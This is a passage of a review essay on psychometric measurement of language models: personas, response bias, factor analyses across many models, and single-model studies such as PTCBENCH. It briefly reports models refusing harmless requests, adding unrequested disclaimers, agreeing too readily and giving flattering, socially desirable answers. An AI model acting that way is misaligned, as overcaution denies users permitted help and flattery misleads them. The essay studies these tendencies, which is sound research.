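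The persona affected the answers in sensible ways. Changing a respondent's role on the card shifted the models' answers by 0.49 human standard deviations, compared with a difference of 0.46 between real employees. For education, the figures were 0.33 and 0.44. But the answers were too uniform. A synthetic respondent's answers across items had a standard deviation of 0.79, compared with 1.19 for a real respondent, and a simple classifier could tell every model's answers from human ones almost perfectly. A prediction formula fitted to the synthetic answers did worse on real people than guessing the average for everyone.

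### How much of a person a persona carries

A persona could still work as a stand-in for a particular individual if it held enough information. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested this by splitting every answer into four parts:

answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

The item mean is the average answer to a question. The person signal is a person's tendency to answer higher or lower than others across all questions. The person-by-item signal is the remaining part of an answer that the same person would repeat on another occasion, such as liking jazz more than most people do and cilantro less. Noise is whatever changes between occasions.

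Separating person-by-item signal from noise requires people to answer the same items twice. Ahn and colleagues used a public data set in which about 2,000 people did this, roughly four weeks apart. After item means were removed, 54.8% of the remaining variance was person-by-item signal, 6.4% was person signal and 38.8% was noise. A predictor could therefore be expected to account for at most 61.2% of that variance, the sum of the two signals.

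The language model's predictions accounted for 5.28%, or about 9% of what was possible. They recovered around a third of the small person signal and a tenth of the large person-by-item signal, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal. In all four data sets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the item mean for everybody was more accurate than using the model's predictions, although the model had received a description of each person.

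The person-by-item part of this split matters most for traits because it contains most of what a trait score is meant to capture. An extravert, for example, gives higher ratings only on questions where extraversion makes a difference, not on all of them.

In a second data set, adding detail to the persona raised the share of variance accounted for only slightly, from 0.10% with an empty persona to 2.19% with demographic details and 4.44% with each person's full record from earlier surveys, including personality measures. The model did use these descriptions, because swapping them between participants reduced the share to nearly zero. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better than GPT-4.1. Training on human answers widened the spread of predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the person-by-item signal recovered by the predictions fell from 4.31 percentage points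 to 1.71.

So a model can be made to vary as much as people do without matching how any particular people vary. Ahn and colleagues can't tell whether the personas lack the relevant information or the model fails to use it. At least part of the problem lies with the model, because a simple regression on the same records, which also learned from other participants' answers to each item, accounted for 9.00% of the variance in the second data set, about twice as much as the model did.

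### The same answers, 17% or 98%

Two studies seem to contradict each other about how much personas matter. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) attributes 92.3% of the variance in questionnaire scores to the persona. *The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) found that for many items, prompt changes that should make no difference account for more variation than the persona.

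Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The personas had low, moderate or high levels of attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and in a fourth condition the models had no persona. They used three versions of each persona prompt and ran each combination 50 times. In every run, a model wrote an account of a working day and rated itself on 12 ADHD items, for a total between 0 and 36. Three language models that had not seen the persona then rated the account on the same scale.

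| Condition | Self-rating, mean | Self-rating, standard deviation | Rating of the account, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ADHD | 1.22 | 1.51 | 0.35 |
| No persona | 14.70 | 4.45 | 2.19 |
| Moderate ADHD | 18.50 | 3.99 | 15.60 |
| High ADHD | 29.00 | 2.59 | 20.00 |

These figures closely reproduce the published result that the persona accounts for 92.3% of the variance. This share is B / (B + W), where B is the variance of the condition means and W is the average variance within a condition. Weighting each condition by its number of runs gives B = 118.3 and W = 9.4, for a share of 93%.

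The same formula shows what would have happened with other personas. Each row below keeps only two of the conditions, weighted equally, and everything else is unchanged.

| Conditions kept | B | W | Share due to persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and high | 192.9 | 4.5 | 98% |
| Moderate and high | 27.6 | 11.3 | 71% |
| No persona and moderate | 3.6 | 17.9 | 17% |

The models, questionnaire and answers are the same in every row. B grows with the square of the distance between the personas, so the share mostly reflects how far apart the researcher set them. Personas that run from almost no symptoms to nearly all of them will account for most of the variance in a questionnaire about those symptoms.

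Schwager and colleagues took five ready-made personas from a public collection, without choosing them to differ on any trait, and gave the 44-item Big Five inventory and a questionnaire on dark traits to 13 small open-weight models. For each item, they crossed the five personas with five wordings each of the persona, the task instruction and the item, and with five sets of answer labels, such as 1 to 5 or A to E. Only the persona's content was supposed to affect the answers.

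Schwager and colleagues recorded the probability of each answer and measured how far, in scale points, probability has to move to turn one distribution of answers into another. Between prompts that meant the same thing, this distance on the Big Five inventory averaged between 0.5 and 1.05 points on a five-point scale. Changing the instruction or the option labels usually shifted the answers more than rewording the persona or the item. They then calculated an artefact share, the variation explained by the four irrelevant components divided by the variation explained by all five. It was above 50% for most items in most models. The share was lower in larger models, but some items stayed above 50% even at 14 billion parameters.

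This share compares the sum of four components with a single one, the persona. If the persona explained 15% of the variation and each of the other components 5%, the artefact share would be 20 / 35, or 57%, even though the persona explained three times as much as any other component. The share also depends on how far apart the personas are. If they were twice as far apart and everything else stayed the same, the persona's component would be four times as large and the artefact share would fall to 20 / 80, or 25%. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that their personas may contain too little trait content to anchor the answers.

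So the two results don't conflict. The studies differ in more than the personas. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues summed 12 items, which averages out some of the quirks of single items. They also tried three prompt wordings rather than hundreds and used much larger models. Nobody has yet run the full set of irrelevant changes on the largest current models.

The same arithmetic applies to the 0.67 correlation between questionnaire scores and social media posts. The characters in that test ranged from extremely low to extremely high on a trait, while people in an ordinary sample differ much less. If the spread of the characters' scores were halved and the scatter in the posts stayed the same, the correlation would drop to about 0.41, close to the 0.38 found in people. The models' questionnaire scores may therefore predict their posts no better than people's scores predict theirs.

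### The model without a persona

Researchers can avoid choosing personas themselves by drawing them from a real population, as the Lithuanian audit did with its profile cards. This settles how much the personas should differ, but Ahn and colleagues found that it does not make the model answer as the people described would. Researchers who want to know how traits covary among people still need to survey people.

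Personas work better as a sample of characters. If the persona is the individual, a questionnaire can rank the characters that GPT-4o plays, and Serapio-García and colleagues showed that the ranking holds up on a second questionnaire and carries over to what the characters write. This could help someone designing fictional patients for training nurses, for example. But the characters can fade during a long conversation. Over 18 turns in Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues' second experiment, outside ratings fell by 3.5 points for the high-ADHD personas and 2.4 for the moderate ones, while the personas' questionnaire self-ratings hardly changed.

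None of this validates a profile of GPT-4o itself. If GPT-4o rated every character one point too high on agreeableness, the correlations across characters and α would not change, because neither depends on the average. Serapio-García and colleagues report that instruction tuning pushed the averages of Llama 2 and Mixtral toward socially desirable traits and away from neuroticism. Their reliability and validity tests cannot show whether those averages are right.

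The ADHD data allow a rough check on whether what holds across personas also holds for a model that has none. Among the three personas, higher self-ratings went with higher ratings of the accounts. On a straight line between the low and moderate personas, a self-rating of 14.7 would go with an outside rating of about 12. Without a persona, the models rated themselves at 14.7, and the accounts they wrote scored 2.19. The comparison rests on averages over seven models and on one kind of writing, but the gap is large. A relation that held whenever the models played a character failed in the one condition that a profile of the model would describe. (Whether the structure that does appear across characters comes from what a model has learned about people is a further question.)

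## Many models in place of a sample of people

Comparing many models lets a researcher study differences that already exist, rather than ones the researcher chose when writing personas. If many models answer the same questionnaire, each in its ordinary role, their answers form a table with one row per model. This is about as close as anyone can get to the kind of data behind the Big Five. A researcher can factor-analyse the differences between the rows and give each model a position on the resulting dimensions. Those positions describe the models people actually use, rather than characters the models were asked to play.

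### Five factors from 25 models

Juan Manuel Contreras, in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, used language models in place of a sample of people. Contreras wrote 300 items about habits that vary among models, such as agreeing too readily, refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times, always in a fresh conversation. Of the items, 240 were plain statements and 60 described situations with four possible responses. A factor analysis of the plain statements produced five factors, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. None of them corresponded reliably to a Big Five trait.

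Contreras weighted the runs so that each model counted once and the 25 models weren't treated as several hundred respondents. The factors from the first 15 runs closely matched those from the last 15, with a Tucker's coefficient of at least 0.957 for every factor. Both halves contain the same 25 models, so this shows that the models answer consistently, but not that 25 other models would produce the same factors. Leaving out one developer at a time is a harder test, though it removes at most four models. In that test, 90% to 100% of the items stayed on their original factor, but without OpenAI's four models the coefficient for verbosity fell to 0.61.

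The factors were much worse at predicting behaviour. Contreras collected 2,500 answers to everyday requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them on the same five dimensions. Across models, self-description and rated behaviour correlated at 0.09 on average. Guardedness is the most informative case because its ratings were the most reliable, and its correlation was −0.14. The correlation for verbosity was 0.40, but its confidence interval included zero. So the five factors describe reproducible differences in how models answer questions about themselves, but they are mostly poor predictors of how cautious or original a model will be with a user.

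### One component across 45 questionnaires

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) kept the human questionnaires and studied which differences between models these measure. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, empathy, values, anxiety, well-being and other subjects, sending each item in a separate request. For each questionnaire, they extracted the first factor or component and used its weights to give each model one score. They then ran a principal components analysis on the resulting 50-by-45 table of scores.

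The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance and the second for 12.0%. If the 45 scores had been unrelated, the first component would have accounted for about 8%, so they certainly share a large common dimension. Thirty-two of the scores correlated with the first component above 0.5 or below −0.5, which means the models fell in much the same order on questionnaires about empathy, mindfulness and the need for certainty.

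The 47.1% refers to the questionnaire scores, however, which leave out many of the ways the models' answers vary. In the Big Five inventory that Plisiecki and colleagues used, the first component accounts for only 30.4% of the variance in the answers. The procedure also favours a shared component, because anything that influences nearly all of a model's answers will tend to dominate the first factor of each questionnaire, and the narrower differences drop out before the final analysis.

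Plisiecki and colleagues interpret the component partly as experiential self-attribution, meaning how readily a model endorses statements about feelings, sensations and an inner life. They call it the Pinocchio dimension. Models that score high on it tend to agree, for example, that their emotions feel overwhelming when they are upset. When they told the models to answer as a typical human would, variance between models fell by about 61%. They also computed a score from the items on which disagreement shrank most, and it correlated at 0.86 with the component. Some of that correlation is expected because the score and the component use the same original answers.

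Their third piece of evidence comes from three psychology students, who rated items without knowing the hypothesis. Among 289 items, those with more inner-life content correlated more positively with the component, and those that make a person look good correlated more negatively. Desirability had the larger effect, with a standardized coefficient of −0.41 compared with 0.23 for inner life. Six ratings together explained only 22.1% of the differences between items.

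Some of the apparent counterexamples may result from the direction of the answer scale. Seven of the ten items with the most negative correlations belong to one questionnaire about sensitivity to reward and punishment, and they include "Criticism or scolding hurts me quite a bit". A model that claims human experiences should agree with that item. But in the standard version of this questionnaire, 1 means "very true for me" and 4 means "very false for me". If the scores were not reversed before the analysis, models that score high on the component do agree with these items. This would strengthen the self-attribution reading and suggest that the component reflects more than a tendency to choose high numbers.

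Models from the same company can have very different scores on this component. GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest score of any model, −10.34, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.42. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.54 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52.

### Separating trait from response bias

A common dimension can also arise because some models lean toward one end of the answer scale whatever the item says. Sühr and colleagues had noticed in 2023 that models often affirmed both "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". Jelena Meyer, David Garcia and Dirk Wulff turned this kind of inconsistency into a measurement in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They write the answer of respondent i to item j as

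xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θᵢ is the respondent's trait level and bᵢ is the respondent's response bias. The sign kⱼ is +1 for an ordinary (forward-keyed) item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise ε, which leaves two averages per respondent. Before anyone flips the reverse-keyed answers, they are

forward average Fᵢ = θᵢ + bᵢ

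reverse average Rᵢ = 2m − θᵢ + bᵢ

The trait pushes the two averages in opposite directions and the bias pushes them in the same direction. Multiplying out the covariance across respondents gives

Cov(F, R) = Var(b) − Var(θ) + Cov(θ, b) − Cov(b, θ) = Var(b) − Var(θ)

A positive covariance therefore means that respondents differ more in bias than in the trait. If bias and the trait are unrelated, F and R each have variance Var(θ) + Var(b). Their correlation is then ρ = (Var(b) − Var(θ)) / (Var(b) + Var(θ)), and bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance.

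Four invented models show how this works for extraversion on a scale from 1 to 5, where the midpoint is 3.

| Model | Trait θ | Bias b | Forward average | Reverse average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2 | +0.6 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| B | 2.8 | +0.6 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| C | 3.2 | −0.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| D | 2.8 | −0.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The trait has a variance of 0.04 and the bias a variance of 0.36. The forward averages deviate from their mean of 3 by 0.8, 0.4, −0.4 and −0.8, and the reverse averages by 0.4, 0.8, −0.8 and −0.4. Each model's two deviations multiply to 0.32, so the covariance is also 0.32, or 0.36 − 0.04. Dividing by the variance of 0.4 gives a correlation of 0.8, and the share of variance due to bias is (1 + 0.8)/2, or 90%. On a questionnaire with only forward items, B would score higher than C, although C has the higher trait level.

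Meyer and colleagues applied the test to 56 instruction-tuned models, 46 with public weights and 10 proprietary. Each model answered a 300-item Big Five inventory, with every item in a fresh conversation. They compared the results with those of 20,993 people. The table shows the correlation between forward and reverse averages. The middle column leaves out five models that gave the same number for every item.

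| Trait | 56 models | 51 models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.73 | 0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.64 | 0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | 0.81 | 0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | 0.68 | 0.59 | −0.82 |

Every correlation is positive for models and negative for people. Bias accounts for 81 to 90% of the variance between models, against 9 to 16% between people. Larger open models were only slightly less biased than small ones, and the differences were not significant. The proprietary models were less biased, with about as much bias as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness and about twice as much on openness and extraversion. There were only ten of them, which is too few to say much about that group by itself.

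The same problem appeared when Meyer and colleagues added 24 measures of risk-taking, some questionnaires and some choices between gambles. The more evenly a measure balanced its forward and reverse items, the less consistent the models' answers were. Across the 29 measures, this correlation was −0.95 for the models and −0.41 for people. On measures with hardly any reverse items, Cronbach's α for the models ranged from 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally take as good evidence of a trait. On balanced measures, the items hardly correlated.

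Meyer and colleagues conclude that these profiles are artefacts of the instrument. That is convincing for one-sided questionnaires, but the 81 to 90% needs careful reading, because it describes the answers before the two kinds of item are combined. Combining them cancels much of the bias. With a forward items and r reverse items, a trait score works out as

score = θ + b(a − r)/(a + r)

The neuroticism scale in the inventory has 33 forward and 27 reverse items, so only a tenth of the bias gets into the score. If models A, B, C and D took that scale, the bias would contribute a variance of 0.0036 and the trait, θ, would contribute 0.04. Differences in scores on a balanced inventory therefore mostly reflect θ. But models differ so little in θ that an observer who knows their scores learns very little about them.

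θ may not be a personality trait either. A language model that always gives the flattering answer will agree that it is kind and deny that it is cruel, so its answers to forward and reverse items will move in opposite directions, just as they would if it were agreeable. Replication Index describes a model of human ratings by Anusic and colleagues that separates this evaluative bias from agreement regardless of content. As Meyer and colleagues acknowledge, the forward-reverse test counts evaluative bias as part of the trait, so the 10 to 19% it attributes to the trait is an upper limit on the share due to anything beyond that bias.

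Part of what Meyer and colleagues call bias could also be the self-attribution that Plisiecki and colleagues describe. A model that denies having any inner life will disagree with both "I worry about things" and "I feel relaxed most of the time", and the test will record a negative response bias. Self-attribution can't account for all of the bias, since a model that prefers the option labelled A in a choice between gambles isn't making a claim about its feelings. Running the forward-reverse test on the 45 questionnaires would help show how much the two overlap.

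### How far apart the models are

Bias makes up most of the difference between models, but that difference could still be large or small. To measure it, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) used 244 models from 49 families in *Personality Without Persons?*. They first checked whether the items of five Big Five inventories make sense for a language model. The original human items did not meet their standard, but adapted versions could. They then gave the best inventory to all 244 models. Differences between models made up only 3% of the total variance in scores.

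Four of the five traits were also nearly indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92 between them across models. A tendency to give socially desirable answers would produce this pattern, and so would a response bias if the items were unbalanced. Zierahn and colleagues do not settle on a single explanation, but they found that instruction-tuned models had moved toward socially desirable traits compared with their base versions.

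*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found no floor or ceiling effects in the Big Five self-reports of the models it tested, so the scores were not bunched at the ends of the scale, where differences between models can't show. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports that models generally score higher than people on agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect, and cluster more tightly. They overlap with people to a large extent only on extraversion.

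With a 3% share, the scores are weak measures of how models differ, but they still carry some information. Suppose one model's average is one standard deviation above another's, where the standard deviation is that of the models' averages. If we take one answer from each and treat answers as normally distributed, the first model's answer will be higher only about 55% of the time. Averaging helps, as it did with Fleeson's participants. If the other 97% were independent noise, averages of 60 answers would have a reliability of 0.65, and averages of 1,000 would have 0.97. Repeated testing might therefore rank models consistently on differences too small for any user to notice.

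A factor analysis across models uses only the differences between them, so it cannot detect anything they all share. If training made every model equally agreeable, agreeableness would contribute nothing to the factors, however strongly it shaped each model's conversations. Models that show little trait variance between them could therefore still share a marked and stable character.

### Individuality in word ratings

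Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, looked for differences outside questionnaires. They asked 10 open-weight models to rate words on 14 qualities, such as how pleasant, concrete, masculine or feminine, or moral a word is. The vocabulary came to 107,083 words, and each model rated every word five times on all 14 qualities, for a total of 74.9 million usable ratings. For one quality, they split the rating of word i by model j on repetition k as

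yᵢⱼₖ = μ + τᵢ + βⱼ + ιᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₖ

The overall mean is μ, and τᵢ is the part of a word's rating that the models share. The bias βⱼ is a model's tendency to rate everything high or low, ιᵢⱼ is the model's remaining deviation on a particular word, and ε is variation between repetitions. If a model rated "knife" as more masculine than the other models did, and "ribbon" as less masculine by the same amount, it would have no overall bias, and both deviations would appear in ι.

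On average, the models' individual views (ι) accounted for 16.9% of the variance and the shared part for 32.1%. ι was smallest for pleasantness, at 4.8%, and largest for gender association, at 34.0%. Kriegmair and Wulff also simulated data without any individual views, and there the estimate of ι never exceeded 0.033%. A model's deviations on one quality were easier to predict from its own deviations on the other 13 than from those of other models, by a factor of 1.74 to 3.43. The models thus have consistent individual patterns that neither bias nor chance can explain.

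This result fits with those of Zierahn and Meyer and their colleagues, because a trait score averages over items. A model's idiosyncratic responses to single words or items largely cancel in an average, leaving the bias plus whatever pattern the items share. In the notation of Kriegmair and Wulff, extraversion would be a pattern within ι, with a model deviating upwards on forward items and downwards on reverse ones. So models may differ greatly in ways that no set of five averages captures.

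There is too little evidence to call these patterns personality. Kriegmair and Wulff did not reduce them to a few dimensions, and data from 10 models could yield at most nine dimensions. The five repetitions used the same prompt, so some of ι may come from that prompt's wording. Kriegmair and Wulff also leave open whether the patterns persist in a richer context or predict behaviour. Still, a researcher looking for lasting differences between models would do better to start from such data than from more Big Five scores.

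### Which models make up the sample

Factor analysis needs many more respondents than most of these studies have. Answers from 25 models can vary in at most 24 independent directions, even on a 240-item questionnaire. Plisiecki and colleagues had complete answers from 39 models on the 60-item Big Five inventory, from nine on a 39-item anxiety inventory, and from two on a coping questionnaire. Two complete respondents always yield a single component, because they can differ from each other in only one direction. The final analysis used a zero in place of a coping score for the other 48 models.

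#### Relatives in the sample

Many of the models in these samples are also related, because developers make new models by training existing ones further. The descendants keep much of what the original learned. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 public models built on the Llama-7B design and sorted them into six family trees, each descended from one model trained from scratch. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) collected 455 small, widely downloaded models with documented ancestors, some of them three generations from the original.

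Models from the same family add less information than unrelated models do. If a sample has n models in families of size s, and r is the correlation between models in the same family, the sample is equivalent to roughly n/(1 + (s − 1)r) independent models. The 244 models studied by Zierahn and colleagues average five to a family, so they would be equivalent to about 80 independent models if r were 0.5, and only 49 if r were 1. Nobody has measured r for these models, but the distance between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro suggests that it may be low on some dimensions.

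Linguists have the same difficulty, since languages inherit features from common ancestors. *Computational Typology* (2025) recommends a model in which each language's value is the sum of a family part and a part of its own, so that the analyst can estimate a correlation at each level. Separating the levels makes the estimates less precise. In one of the paper's examples, the correlation at the level of single languages is 0.50, with an interval from −0.67 to 0.98. A researcher who separated model families from single models using 50 rows of data should expect estimates about as imprecise.

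Even models from unrelated developers are not fully independent, because they learn from much the same text. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models from different developers on the features of the world's writing systems. The models differed in which scripts they knew well but misjudged the same features in the same direction. Leaving out one developer at a time, as Contreras did, can't reveal a dependence that all the models share.

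#### A population nobody has defined

Psychologists can say which population their samples represent, such as English-speaking adults in one country. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that researchers who study the inner workings of models struggle to specify the population their models come from. Two studies chose their models in reasonable ways that define different populations. Meyer and colleagues took nearly every open instruction-tuned model on Hugging Face with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, then added ten proprietary ones. Kriegmair and Wulff deliberately favoured recent releases over established families such as Llama.

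The choice of models can change the results even if the models themselves stay the same. Suppose four more models join A to D, with no response bias and trait levels of 3.6, 3.6, 2.4 and 2.4. Across all eight, the trait has a variance of 0.2 and the bias a variance of 0.18, so the share of variance due to bias falls from 90% to 47%. Meyer and colleagues' figures shift a little in this way when they drop the five models that always gave the same number.

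It isn't obvious how much each model should count. Counting every published model equally gives a lot of influence to small variants that hardly anyone runs, and a single company could change the norms by releasing ten more of them. If we weighted models by how many people use them, a handful would make up nearly the whole population, too few for a factor analysis. The population also changes with every release, so a model that is high in extraversion in spring could be average by autumn even if its weights stayed the same.

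#### The same loadings for every item and every model

Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, treats models as respondents to benchmarks. He argues that a simple average ignores differences between questions, since some are harder than others and some distinguish models better. Trait scores have the same weakness. In Meyer and colleagues' equation, θ affects every item equally strongly, apart from the sign. If "I like parties" depends heavily on extraversion and "I am full of energy" hardly does, part of what the equation attributes to trait and bias is due to the items. To correct for such differences, Federiakin estimates a separate loading for each item, which again requires many respondents.

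Contreras fits one factor model to 25 language models, so each item's estimated loading on a factor such as guardedness still has to be the same for every model. A single model might use "cautious" and "careful" in a way that places them on different factors, but the table can't show this because each model contributes only one set of averages. Contreras's 30 runs per item can't show it either, because answers from separate conversations with the same prompt do not covary.

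### From the differences to a single model

Suppose all of these problems were solved, and thousands of independent models from a well-defined population answered balanced items in a way that showed five clean factors. The factors would describe how models differ from one another. They would imply nothing about how any one model varies from one request to the next, unless the process were close enough to ergodic for the loadings to carry over.

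In the invented figures below, two models answer programming questions and health questions. Each entry gives the average length of an answer in words and the number of disclaimers in it.

| Model | Programming questions | Health questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 450 words, 1 disclaimer | 150 words, 3 disclaimers | 300 words, 2 disclaimers |
| Q | 650 words, 3 disclaimers | 350 words, 5 disclaimers | 500 words, 4 disclaimers |

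Model Q writes longer answers and adds more disclaimers than model P, so a study of many such models would find a verbosity factor on which answer length and disclaimers both load positively. That factor is useful for choosing between P and Q. But within each model, longer answers have fewer disclaimers, a reversal like the one among the typists.

Contreras's data already give reason for doubt at an easier step. The plain statements and the described situations were meant to measure the same tendencies, but the models' order on one was unrelated to their order on the other (average correlation −0.07). Individual models' self-descriptions also differed from how human raters saw them. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but raters found it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but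 raters placed it nearly two standard deviations above.

The missing evidence has to come from observing one model at a time in many situations. If the behaviors that make up verbosity, such as disclaimers and length, varied together within P as they do between models, the between-model factor would describe something about P itself. If they did not, P's verbosity score would still place it below Q, but the score would describe P's behavior poorly.

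## One model studied as a single case across situations

A researcher can study how one model varies by observing it under many conditions and analysing only that model's data, as some psychologists do with a single person. This approach treats one set of weights as the individual, and differences in its behaviour across prompts as variation within that individual.

### Cattell's P-technique

Raymond Cattell's method for studying one person is called P-technique, and the usual analysis of many people is called R-technique. Both use the same factor model, but in P-technique each row of the table is an occasion in one person's life. Cattell's 54-day study of the ulcer patient was an early example. Because the data come from one person, θ describes that person's changing state, and the loading λⱼ measures how much their answer to "I am talkative" changes when their extraverted state changes.

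P-technique can't detect a trait that never varies. If Ann were equally extraverted every day, her daily answers would show no extraversion factor. A model that is equally polite in every situation would show no politeness factor, even if politeness were its most obvious characteristic.

A person's occasions are not independent. A bad mood on Tuesday often lasts into Wednesday, so 54 successive days provide less information than 54 unrelated ones. A language model that starts a fresh conversation, with any memory feature switched off, carries nothing over from the last one. Repeating one situation separates the model's typical response from random variation, but produces no covariance between items asked separately. As with personas, all the structure that P-technique can find in such data comes from differences between the situations.

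### What takes the place of time

A model with fixed weights does not change over time. If a researcher asks it the same question in March and in June, with the same prompt and settings, both answers come from the same probability distribution. To study how the model varies across situations, the researcher has to change something in the input.

The most direct substitute for measuring a person on different days is measuring the model in different situations, such as a complaint from an angry customer, a request for medical advice or a program that won't run. This resembles experience sampling, and the model's states across these situations form a density distribution like the ones Fleeson plotted for people.

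Conversation histories are another substitute for variation between people. A researcher can ask the same question after thirty turns of comforting a grieving user and after thirty turns of debugging. Answers from different points in one long conversation are less useful as separate rows of data, because they follow mostly the same text and so depend on each other, much as measurements of one person on successive days do.

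A researcher can also vary the language. For *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?*, Romero, Fitz and Nakatsuma (2024) tested GPT-3, which OpenAI has long since replaced, in ten languages. They pasted all ten items of a Big Five questionnaire into its web interface as one prompt and asked it to rate itself from 1 to 7 and explain its ratings. The Russian version produced no usable answers. The other nine produced 695 completed questionnaires in total, from 24 in Catalan to 239 in English.

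GPT-3's average agreeableness was 6.13 in English and 3.17 in Spanish. The correlations between traits also differed by language. Extraversion and agreeableness correlated at 0.71 in Chinese and −0.33 in Korean, and at 0.52 when Romero and colleagues pooled all the languages. Chinese and Korean each had fewer than 30 questionnaires, so the correlations would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.19, which probably isn't enough to explain the gap. But the questionnaires were translations, so a difference between two languages could come from the wording of the items as easily as from the model.

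Romero and colleagues then asked whether each trait score followed a single bell curve in each language or a mixture of several. Two curves fitted best for 27 of the 45 distributions, three for 9 and one for 9. The researchers interpreted the mixtures as sub-personalities that the model had failed to integrate. The evidence for this is weak, because each score is the average of two whole numbers and can take only 13 values. When scores bunch at a few values, a mixture can fit best even if there is no second personality. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that the coarse scale adds error and that some of their mixture models failed to converge.

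Even if a distribution has two humps, one individual can produce it. GPT-3 in French might have given two kinds of answer to the same prompt, in the same proportions each time the prompt was run repeatedly.

### When a model is stationary

Stationarity is a strong assumption for people, but repeated runs of a model meet it automatically when the weights, prompt and sampling settings are fixed.

A single-case study needs all its data to come from the same model. With a commercial model, the company can replace the weights behind the product name, or edit the system prompt, during the study without the researcher noticing. A researcher who collects half the data before such a change and half after it has data from two individuals, and the difference between them looks like one individual changing. Using public weights avoids the problem. If the model is commercial, the researcher can repeat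 a small set of prompts every day and check whether the distribution of answers has shifted.

Long conversations are not stationary either. A model responds to much more text at the fiftieth turn than at the fifth, and its behaviour may drift, as that of the ADHD personas did over 18 turns in Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues' experiment.

Drift does not rule out measurement, though. In *Theoretical Equivalence, Measurement Invariance, and the Idiographic Filter*, Borsboom and Dolan (2007) extend the definition of measurement invariance to one individual over time. If Y is an answer and X the individual's state, the condition is

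f(Y | X = x) = f(Y | X = x, T = t) for every state x and time t

where f is the distribution of the answer. Once we know the state, knowing the time should tell us nothing more about the answer. The state itself can do anything, including wandering off and never returning to its starting level.

If a model becomes steadily terser over a long conversation, its terseness can still be measured as long as the items keep the same relation to it. But if the model starts copying its earlier answers after the twentieth turn, that relation has changed, and scores from early and late turns cannot be compared.

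### Twelve places and life events

In the largest experiment of this kind, *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a 60-item Big Five inventory to four models and two agent frameworks, which are programs that run a model through several steps of instructions. Each system answered once in a neutral condition and again in twelve contexts. Six were places, such as a bar or a workplace, and six were life events, such as getting married or losing a job. The experiment produced 39,240 trait records.

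After a prompt about divorce, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion score fell by 10.3 points and its agreeableness score by 5.6, while its neuroticism score rose by 11.6, on scales that run up to 60. The table shows the changes for all six events, each divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

| Event | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
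| Birth of a child | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Divorce | −0.34 | −1.76 | −1.68 | −1.26 | 2.27 |
| New relationship | 0.16 | −0.03 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Marriage | −0.06 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Graduation | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Unemployment | −0.17 | −1.73 | −1.46 | −0.66 | 1.83 |

The prompt contributed substantially to these shifts. It instructed the model to immerse itself fully in the situation and suggested that the place and the event might influence its answers. It also included the model's scores from the neutral test, so the second set of answers was partly a reaction to the first.

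Yu and colleagues checked whether repeated runs agreed. For GPT-4o-mini, the reliability of a single run was 0.67 in the neutral condition and 0.64 in the contexts, while averages of several runs reached 0.91 and 0.85. Because the team repeated any trial whose averaged reliability was below 0.8, these averages could hardly have been much lower.

The size of a shift also depended on the persona. GPT-4o-mini scored about 55 on neuroticism when its prompt called for a high level and about 14 when it called for a low one. Divorce lowered the high score by 2.7 points and raised the low score by 6.2. The limits of the scale account for some of this difference, since a score of 55 out of 60 has little room to rise.

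The paper's comparisons between models are less trustworthy. In its detailed table of life events, Claude Sonnet 4's changes are almost exactly the published human values multiplied by a constant (for example, 1.3 for openness and 1.5 for extraversion). The same table shows Claude's neuroticism falling slightly after divorce, while the text reports a rise of more than 14 points. In the table for places, the standard errors for GPT-OSS-120b and Gemini 2.0 Flash are identical to three decimal places. These columns don't look like independent measurements, and the paper gives no explanation.

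#### Who chooses the situations

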